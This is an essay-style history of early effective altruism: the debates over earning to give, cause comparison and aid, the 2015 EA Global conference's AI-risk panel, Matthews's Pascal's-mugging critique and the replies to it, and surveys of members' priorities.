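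He answers the first question in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health. The drugs raise the patient's quality of life from 0.5 to 0.9 for five years and then add five more years at 0.9, a gain of 6.5 QALYs. Curing the blindness raises the patient's quality of life from 0.4 to 1 for 50 years, a gain of 30. These weights come from surveys and depend on who is asked. Srinivasan notes that dialysis patients rate their lives at 0.56, while people who don't need dialysis guess 0.39.

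### The hundredfold claim and earning to give

MacAskill argues that well-off people can do at least 100 times as much good for others as for themselves with the same money. He starts from studies suggesting that doubling anyone's income raises their well-being by the same amount, whatever they earned before. If so, well-being rises with the logarithm of income, and the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the recipient's income. According to the book's figures, as given in Giving What We Can's *Doing Good Better review*, an extra $28,000 for a typical American worker, who already earns that much, does as much good as an extra $220 for a poor Indian farmer. That is a ratio of about 127, so "at least 100" is a rounded figure.

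The claim applies best to small gifts spread among many people. If one farmer received $2,200, his income would rise elevenfold, which is about three and a half doublings rather than ten. It also compares people, not charities, and a particular charity may do better or worse than handing over cash.

In 2018 the blogger Alexey Guzey disputed several of the book's sources, including its graph of income and well-being, in *William MacAskill misrepresents the evidence underlying his key arguments*. Votes on his Effective Altruism Forum post split exactly evenly, and MacAskill replied to him there. The practical conclusion would hold even if the relationship between income and well-being were weaker, since a gift that did only 20 times as much good for the farmer would still be worth making.

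MacAskill bases his case for earning to give on the fourth question. A doctor in a poor country might save 300 lives over a 40-year career, but another doctor in the same job would have saved most of them. A financier who gives $50,000 a year to the Against Malaria Foundation for 40 years gives $2 million. At MacAskill's estimate of $3,400 per life saved, that saves around 580 people who would otherwise have died.

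The *New York Times* columnist David Brooks had objected that such work might weaken the ideals that led someone to take it. Others worried about the harm banks do. Singer answered that if you refuse the job, someone else will do the same harm and donate nothing. He acknowledged the uncomfortable implication that a guard at Auschwitz did nothing wrong if refusing would only have brought in a replacement at least as bad.

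MacAskill had once made a similar argument but had partly withdrawn it by the time of Srinivasan's review. He now thought that a person who goes into banking probably does increase the number of bankers, so he no longer recommended the parts of the industry he considered harmful. Wiblin (2015), in *Effective altruists love systemic change*, wrote that under 20% of people should earn to give and that the practice was too popular among 80,000 Hours' followers.

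### Extinction and AI in the two books

Singer leaves human extinction to his last chapter, which takes up less than a tenth of the book. AI is the final item in a list of risks that also includes asteroids, nuclear war, pandemics and runaway nanotechnology, and its entry is two sentences long. He doubts Bostrom's premise that failing to create future people is a loss comparable to the deaths of people already alive. He sets out an alternative view, that we should make lives go well if they will exist anyway but have no duty to create more of them. On that view, extinction is still terrible for those it kills, but most of the astronomical value in Bostrom's argument disappears.

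When Singer returns to AI, his worry differs somewhat from Bostrom's. He writes that the replacement of humans by other conscious, intelligent beings would not in itself be catastrophic, impartially considered. He is concerned with whether the machines would promote the well-being of all sentient creatures. He sees some reason to hope they would without any special effort by us, because good reasoners are better able to take an impartial view. But Bostrom claims that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, and if Bostrom is right, Singer's hope has little support.

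Singer advises recruiting more effective altruists through causes like poverty, which attract more people than preventing extinction does. He expects some of the recruits to take up existential risk later. When Vox journalist Dylan Matthews asked Singer which existential risk concerned him most, Singer chose asteroids because he could see how people might reduce that risk.

MacAskill says less on the subject. In a late chapter, he compares causes by scale, neglectedness and tractability, essentially the tests Open Philanthropy used. He lists global catastrophic risks alongside causes such as extreme poverty, factory farming and criminal justice reform. No chapter title mentions AI, and when Srinivasan criticised the movement's interest in AI, she drew on reports of a conference rather than on the book.

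### Can anyone compare causes?

The guide-dog example had already provoked an attack in 2013. Ken Berger, who ran the evaluator Charity Navigator, and Robert Penna, one of its consultants, accepted that donors should look for the best charity within a cause. But they thought it "moralistic" and "elitist" to rank one cause above another, and called the movement "defective altruism".

MacAskill replied in *What Charity Navigator Gets Wrong About Effective Altruism* with the example of a person who can save either a family of five from a burning house or a $20,000 painting from the garage next door. He argued that someone who saves the painting out of a passion for art has plainly made a mistake, and that a donor who gives $20,000 to a gallery instead of a charity that could save several lives is morally no different. He added that hospitals also rank people's needs every day when they treat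 heart attacks before coughs.

Penna's second defence was that the choice of cause is a matter of individual conscience. MacAskill answered that this is true of choices that affect nobody else, such as whom to sleep with, but that a donor's choice can decide whether other people live.

If Berger and Penna were right that nobody can weigh one person's interests against another's, the principle behind effective altruism would fail. The burning house example is enough to refute their claim. It helps less with closer comparisons, such as schooling against sight, and MacAskill concedes that some comparisons may have no correct answer. He claims only that donors can do a great deal of good by getting the easy ones right.

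### Aid and institutions

In July 2015 the *Boston Review* published an essay by Singer with a set of replies. In one, the economist Daron Acemoglu worried about what happens when charities take over the work of governments. If private guards keep a neighbourhood safe, people may wonder why they should pay for the police. If foreign donors provide health care, citizens have less reason to trust their state or hold it to account. He also doubted that anyone could measure the most important effects. Political reform may do more for long-term growth than any health programme, and a group like Amnesty International may help to bring it about, but no trial can measure the group's contribution.

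The economist Angus Deaton, who won the Nobel prize that October, went further, arguing that randomised trials of aid miss its political side effects and that the main problem in poor countries is bad government rather than lack of money. He wrote that President Paul Kagame of Rwanda was "farming" children, keeping more of them alive in exchange for foreign support for his oppressive rule. Deaton said students who wanted to help should go to Washington or London and campaign against the arms trade and unfair trade deals.

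Rwanda's health minister, writing as Dr Agnes (2015), replied in *Angus Deaton's Cartoonish Moral Calculus* that Deaton's theory assumed Africans don't love their children. That is a fair complaint about the metaphor, but it doesn't settle whether aid helps rulers ignore their people.

Singer pointed out that Deaton's own book had acknowledged a strong case for aid against diseases such as HIV/AIDS and smallpox. Deaton had also complained that nobody asks the poor whether they want to take part. Singer replied that people can refuse GiveDirectly's cash, and those who accept it aren't told how to spend it. He said effective altruists would support reform wherever its expected value was higher. Until then, he argued, "Band-Aids" that treated only symptoms would still save lives and preserve sight.

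In *The Slippery Utilitarian*, the blogger Ben Kuhn considered the forum perhaps the most thorough criticism effective altruism had received. The title is his name for Singer's argument about reform. If a principle tells people to adopt any better strategy, critics can't refute it by pointing to a better strategy. But the people applying the principle may not have looked hard enough for one, and in 2015 GiveWell's top charities were still delivering health programmes and cash.

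Acemoglu's and Deaton's objections are therefore mostly about application. If bed nets weaken governments, an expected-value calculation should count the damage. In a later interview, *Julia Galef and Angus Deaton podcast discussion of RCT*, Deaton agreed when Galef suggested that he thought the movement's programmes did some good but political activism would do more. Acemoglu's point about measurement is harder to accommodate, because a calculation is little use if nobody can estimate its largest term.

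Two other contributors challenged the principle itself. The political theorist Iason Gabriel argued that maximising total well-being leads donors to pass over the people who are hardest to help, such as those who are disabled or live in remote places. Jennifer Rubenstein, also a political theorist, objected that the movement treated poor people as beneficiaries rather than members and encouraged donors to see themselves as saviours. Singer replied to Gabriel that effective altruists disagree about whether justice matters for its own sake. They do disagree, but a donor who values justice for its own sake may have to choose different charities.

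### Systemic change and the turn to AI

Halfway through MacAskill's book, Srinivasan set up a regular donation to GiveDirectly. But she found that the book did not discuss the sources of global misery, such as debt, war and the exploitation of labour, and that it used the word "oppression" only once. She argued that its method could estimate the value of a career in Parliament but not of an attempt to reorganise society, and so would favour keeping the world as it is.

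Wiblin had already answered a version of this on 8 July. He called the idea that effective altruists oppose systemic change the most widespread criticism of the movement and "bizarre on its face", since they will back whatever works best. Srinivasan accepted that the principle allowed even for revolution, and that some members were working on factory farming and immigration reform. She objected to what the method tends to select in practice, and saying that effective altruists are open to systemic change doesn't answer that objection. Freiman (2025) argues in *Is Effective Altruism Anti-political?* that the prevailing versions of the objection are mistaken.

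Srinivasan had a different criticism of the argument for AI research, which was that she suspected this kind of reasoning lets people reach whatever conclusion they like. Bostrom had estimated that 10⁵² people might live in the future. If that estimate has a 1% chance of being right, cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would save 10³⁰ expected lives, which outweighs saving everyone now alive. She also noted how well it suited donors in Silicon Valley to hear that computing research was the most important cause.

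That is a good reason to distrust such calculations, but it doesn't show that the danger is small. It also doesn't address the argument Open Philanthropy had published a month earlier, which relied on a plausible risk within decades rather than a tiny chance of saving 10⁵² people.

Srinivasan's deepest disagreement with MacAskill was about personal ties. MacAskill had visited a hospital in Ethiopia and hugged women with fistula, a severe childbirth injury, but decided not to give to the foundation that supports it because he could do more good elsewhere. He thought that favouring these women because he happened to have met them would be arbitrary and unfair to others. Srinivasan replied that all our friends and relatives are people we happen to have met. In her view, we should comfort a grieving friend because she is our friend, whether or not we have done enough good that week.

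Singer's book allows parents to put their own children first, partly because children do better with parents who love them more than they love strangers. In the *Boston Review* he suggested that someone who had lost a child to leukaemia might give a little to leukaemia research and more to a charity that does more good. Both answers justify attachment largely by its results. Srinivasan rejects that kind of justification, so this objection applies to the principle itself.

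*Thread for discussing critical review of Doing Good Better* called the review some of the most thoughtful criticism from outside the effective altruism community in some time and urged members to learn from it.

### Later views

Singer's and MacAskill's views on extinction later diverged. MacAskill's next book for a general audience, *What We Owe the Future* (2022), was mainly about the long-term future and discussed AI at length. Singer stayed closer to his 2015 position. Oxford Political Review's *Is AI Safety Rather Speculative Long-Termism* (2019) quotes him as calling the chances of an existential catastrophe "relatively small" and finding it difficult to choose between reducing them and helping "concrete people". A tenth-anniversary edition of *Doing Good Better* has revised text, but the publisher printed the old references by mistake, so MacAskill supplied the new ones online in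 *Updated References & Errata* (2025).

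## What happened at EA Global 2015, and why did its focus on AI cause a dispute?

Effective Altruism Outreach, a small group within CEA, promoted Singer's and MacAskill's books in 2015 and ran the movement's main conference that summer. Leverage Research had organised the earlier Summits. EA Outreach announced a "reimagining" of the event as three linked conferences on three continents. When it appealed for £139,000 to fund the year's work, one commenter asked whether CEA was becoming so central that its failure could damage the whole movement. Another thought the handover of the Summit might be an example of this centralisation, though a reasonable one if nobody else would have run it.

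The new conferences were called EA Global. They were held on Google's campus in Mountain View, California, from 31 July to 2 August, in Oxford from 28 to 30 August, and in Melbourne. The organisers reported that total attendance was 400% higher than at the 2014 Summit, which would mean nearly 900 people if the Summit drew the expected 175. They estimated that the events had brought at most 110 new people into the movement.

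### The programme and the panel

Kaufman's index of the Mountain View recordings, *EA Global Videos* (2015), lists about 30 sessions. Most were not tied to any one cause, such as talks on rationality, entrepreneurship, careers and how to run a local group. One session covered global poverty, with Eva Vivalt of the research group AidGrade, Michael Faye of GiveDirectly, and Kaufman himself. Kaufman writes in *Why Global Poverty?* (2015) that he had expected to be on a panel and learned about two hours beforehand that he was giving a talk. Another session covered animal advocacy, with speakers including Nick Cooney of The Humane League. At Oxford, Fistula Foundation's CEO, Kate Grant, described the charity's work for women in Africa and Asia, according to the foundation's *CEO Kate Grant Speaks at Oxford University*.

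The panel on superintelligence, held on the second morning, was the Mountain View session that people remembered. Daniel Dewey, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, moderated. The panellists were Bostrom, Russell, Nate Soares of MIRI, and Musk, who had promised $10 million for AI safety research that January. The organisers scheduled nothing else at the same time and had to open an overflow room, where some people still had to stand.

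A full record of the discussion is hard to find. Kaufman's index marks the recording as missing, and later accounts of the panel cover its prominence more than what each speaker said. The encyclopaedia article *Effective Altruism Global* cites a report in *Inc.* magazine headlined "Elon Musk: AI Is Going to Happen. Let's Prepare For It", which gives the gist of Musk's position.

### Matthews's criticism

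Dylan Matthews of Vox attended as a journalist and spoke on a panel about the media. Vox published his article, *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), on 10 August. He praised GiveWell and the movement's work on factory farming, but the article's full title ended "I came away … worried." The next day, The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015) summarised his article for people who work in charities.

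Matthews began by calling the movement very white, very male and dominated by the technology industry. Survey evidence supports at least his claim that it was very male. *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, by Hurford, Reese and colleagues, recorded 498 men and 156 women among members, so about three-quarters of those who answered were men.

This made him suspect that people with computer science degrees had persuaded one another that their own subject offered the best way to save the world. Several attendees had told him that global poverty was a "rounding error" by comparison. He also worried that the movement was putting so much effort into its own growth that it might become very good at expanding but not at helping people.

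He also objected that work on AI safety might make things worse, because the obvious approach was to do more AI research, and that could bring the danger closer.

The last objection was about the arithmetic. When Matthews questioned the case for AI safety, people commonly answered that even a very small chance of reducing the risk outweighed global poverty, because so many people might live in the future. Ball (2021) quotes his reply in *My expected value is bigger than yours*. Suppose a wizard says that humanity will go extinct unless you give him $10 to cast a spell. You almost certainly don't believe him, but if the survival of humanity means 10⁵² future lives, a minuscule chance that he is right is worth more than $10. This is a version of Pascal's mugging, and anyone who would refuse the wizard but not the AI researchers needs a reason for treating them differently.

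### Bostrom's numbers

Matthews first offered a modest version of the argument, reported in Boing Boing (2015). About 108 billion people had lived by 2015. If humanity lasts another 50 million years on current trends, the total will be about 3 quadrillion, and those 108 billion will make up 0.0036% of it.

Bostrom's estimate of 10⁵² lives, which Srinivasan discussed in her review, is far larger because it assumes that people learn to travel between solar systems and to run human minds on computers. He allows a 1% chance that the estimate is correct and considers a reduction of 10⁻²⁰ in the risk of extinction. In *Stop Adding Zeroes*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2015) quotes both Bostrom's statement of the result and Matthews's paraphrase of it, neither of which matches the product of Bostrom's own figures.

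| Version | Working | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Product of Bostrom's figures | 10⁵² × 0.01 × 10⁻²⁰ | 10³⁰ |
| Bostrom's stated result | A hundred billion times a billion lives | 10²⁰ |
| Matthews's paraphrase | A hundred billion more than a billion lives | About 10¹¹ |

Bostrom's stated result is therefore too low by a factor of ten billion, and Matthews changed "times as much" to "more". Neither error affects the argument, since even the smallest figure is more than ten times the number of people now alive. But a calculation that leads to the same conclusion despite an error of a factor of ten billion gives little guidance about how to divide money between causes, which is close to Matthews's complaint.

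### The replies

Ryan Carey, who had launched the Effective Altruism Forum the year before, replied there within a day. In *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* (Carey 2015), he pointed out that MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had introduced Pascal's mugging as an unsolved puzzle, not as advice, and that MIRI had disowned such reasoning years earlier.

Carey mainly argued that the case for AI safety doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. Matthews had questioned whether human-level AI was possible, whether intelligence alone would give a machine power over people, and whether such a machine might be only a tool. Carey thought these doubts justified uncertainty, perhaps near even odds, but certainly not a probability with dozens of zeroes. He borrowed a comparison from Wiblin, that a volunteer on an American presidential campaign has between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 10 million chance of changing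 the result, yet nobody considers volunteering a case of Pascal's mugging.

If one person's career had a 1 in 10 million chance of saving the 8 billion people Carey counted as alive, it would save 800 lives in expectation, not counting anyone in the future. The financier in MacAskill's example would save fewer, about 580. So the case can work without 10⁵² future lives, provided the chance is about that high.

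Carey did not show that a particular donation or career was likely to make AI safer, which does not follow from even odds that AI will be dangerous. When a commenter pressed him on this, he agreed that it was the harder part of the argument. He listed some theoretical results, millions of dollars in donations, a popular book and meetings with the British and German governments, but admitted that none of it yet showed a path to safe AI.

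He answered the charge of self-interest better, arguing that critics call people who worry about AI uninformed if they aren't computer scientists and self-serving if they are. Bostrom began as a philosopher, and Yudkowsky had originally wanted to build AI. Carey answered the objection that research would speed up the danger by saying that the aim was for safety to advance faster than raw capability, and that forecasting and political work didn't require building anything.

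Another attendee defended Matthews in the comments, noting that he had said people at the conference relied on Pascal's mugging, not that MIRI did. This commenter had heard the same argument from them. Carey was defending the best version of the argument, while Matthews had described the version he heard, so both could be right. If they were, many people at the conference held a sensible view for a bad reason.

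Matthews had written that giving $1,000 to MIRI might reduce the chance of catastrophe by about 10⁻¹⁷ or only by about 10⁻⁶⁶, and that nobody could tell which. The gift would save 10³⁵ expected lives at the first figure and less than a trillionth of a life at the second. Alexander replied that nobody should ever use a number like 10⁻⁶⁶. To show how small it is, he imagined that just as a researcher is about to switch on a dangerous AI, a tornado sweeps the researcher up, a meteorite hits them and terrorists blow them up, all just after Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have tied in a presidential election and while the researcher is holding a second winning lottery ticket in a row. He put the probability of all this at 10⁻⁶⁵, ten times Matthews's lower figure.

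The example makes a fair point. At MacAskill's estimate of $3,400 per life, $1,000 given to the Against Malaria Foundation saves about 0.3 lives. If Bostrom's estimate of future lives has a 1% chance of being right, the same donation to MIRI saves more lives in expectation as long as it lowers the risk by more than about 3 × 10⁻⁵¹. A lower guess is hard to defend, unless the donation does nothing or does harm.

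However, a donation might also cause a catastrophe. Its expected benefit depends on the chance that it prevents one minus the chance that it causes one, and this difference could be negative even if neither chance is absurdly small. Alexander's argument is about the size of the effect and doesn't settle its direction. Matthews's worry about speeding up AI is therefore more serious than his worry that the chance of preventing a catastrophe is tiny, though the first received less attention.

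Alexander also defended the principle that when a calculation leads to a strange conclusion, an effective altruist should at least consider trusting it, since otherwise nobody would have chosen deworming pills over the local symphony. A critic could just as easily tell Matthews, who cared a great deal about animals, that chickens were a distraction from poor families. Yet Alexander gave less than a third of his donations to existential risk. He called this "a sanity-preserving exception" and admitted that he couldn't justify it.

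Two CEA staff members, speaking only for themselves, wrote a more conciliatory reply. They said that people focused on AI were a minority whose arguments deserved a hearing, and that dismissing the suffering of the poor was indefensible. They noted that Jacquelline Fuller of Google.org, who directed $100 million a year to causes such as education and development, had given the featured talk just before the AI panel. They conceded that the movement could be self-congratulatory and needed to become more diverse, and called it a "big tent". This sensibly answered the complaint about manners. On the substance, they argued that healthier and better-educated people also improve the long-term future, so poverty was not a rounding error even for someone who cared mainly about later generations. They did not try to show that this benefit was as large as the one Bostrom claimed for preventing extinction.

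### Matthews changes his mind

Eleven years later, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) wrote that it was "extremely, extremely obvious" he had been wrong. He had trusted mainstream institutions to notice if AI was going to matter, and had distrusted anything that sounded like futurism. He now works for the renamed Open Philanthropy, so he is no longer an outside critic, but his admission is specific and fits what has happened to AI since 2015.

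Matthews recalled meeting Chris Olah, who went on to co-found the AI company Anthropic; Amanda Askell, who now shapes the personality of its model Claude; and Buck Shlegeris, who founded the safety group Redwood Research. Their careers show that they were right about AI's importance. But some attendees went on to help build the technology, so his old worry about speeding it up remains unresolved. A commenter on the Forum copy of *The AI people have been right a lot* accepted that the community had been right about AI's progress but thought that whether it had done much about the risk was "a different debate". In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, henryaj was also less willing than Matthews to call the prediction a success.

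### Had AI displaced poverty?

Matthews had written that effective altruism used to be mostly about poverty and was "becoming more and more about" AI. Two surveys of members, from May 2014 and November 2015, give some idea of whether this was true beyond the Mountain View conference.

| | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Members in the sample | 813 | 2,352 |
| What the figures count | Everyone who supports the cause | Those who call it the top priority |
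| Poverty | 579 people | 37% |
| AI | 332 people | No more than 9.4% |

.impact's *The 2015 Survey of Effective Altruists* reports that prioritisation came second to poverty with 9.4%, so AI can't have had more than that. The charities that most respondents gave to were the Against Malaria Foundation, the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative and GiveDirectly.

The two surveys counted different things, so the fall from 332 people to under 10% doesn't mean that support for AI work collapsed. Splitting support for the far future across several answers can also make it look weaker. In 2014, 441 people supported at least one of AI risk, other existential risks and the far future, not so far behind poverty. A commenter on the Forum post of *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists* thought the main message was that the movement's four focus areas had roughly equal support, with the largest having less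 than twice as much as the smallest.

Both surveys reached whoever the organisers could find. Hurford and colleagues advertised theirs on LessWrong but not on the websites of GiveWell or Giving What We Can, so they probably reached too many people interested in AI and too few interested in poverty. That bias makes the lead for poverty more convincing.

So AI had not displaced poverty as members' top priority in 2015. That change may have come later, partly because people changed their minds. In 2015, newcomers were less keen on poverty than longer-standing members. But *Have EA priorities changed over time?* found that by the 2017 survey, people who had joined in 2013 or earlier were much less likely than newer members to rank poverty at or near the top.

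### The argument in 2017

A second dispute concerned what the movement's leaders thought, which the surveys did not cover. Ben Hoffman, a former GiveWell employee who had spoken at Mountain View, published *Effective altruism is self-recommending* (Hoffman 2017) in April 2017. He claimed that the leaders tended to "privately focus on things like AI risk" while the public material was still about poverty, because poverty was easier to explain. Many people had come to the 2015 conference expecting it to focus on poverty and found that it focused on AI. Hoffman himself thought the far future mattered more, but he objected to winning people's trust with one cause and using it for another.

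One commenter replied that the conference had one panel on AI and one set of three talks on poverty, and that people remembered more AI because of Musk. That count is slightly low, since Kaufman's index also lists a talk by Bostrom called "Astronomical Stakes" and a panel on working on existential risk. Still, most of the programme was about neither AI nor poverty.

The organiser Kerry Vaughan denied that the team had tried to steer the movement towards AI. Vaughan said they had wanted a famous speaker and had also tried to get Bill Gates, who would have drawn attention to poverty, but knew of nobody else in that field who was as well known and as easy to reach as Musk. They had scheduled nothing opposite Musk's panel because it would have been unfair to make another speaker face an empty room. This account plausibly explains why Musk dominated the weekend, but it doesn't fully explain why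 the panel was about AI, since he also ran an electric car company and could presumably have talked about energy.

Another participant thought both sides were right. Musk had tilted the programme somewhat toward AI, the Bay Area attracted effective altruists who cared about AI, and a vocal minority had called poverty a rounding error. The participant thought any one of these would have been fine, but together they left some people feeling misled. The same team had run the Oxford conference that month, and the participant, who cared little about AI at the time, had not noticed the problem there.

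Hoffman answered that balance was never the issue. Most of the introduction on the movement's website was effectively an argument for poverty work, with MacAskill's PlayPump as a leading example, and would make little sense as a case for preventing extinction. The other participant, based in London, said members there made a point of telling newcomers how many causes the movement had. They thought a polished five-minute talk on poverty was worthless or worse if the next person the newcomer met cared only about AI.

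Hoffman offered no evidence of how many leaders held the private view he described, but in his 2015 book Singer had openly recommended the strategy Hoffman disliked.
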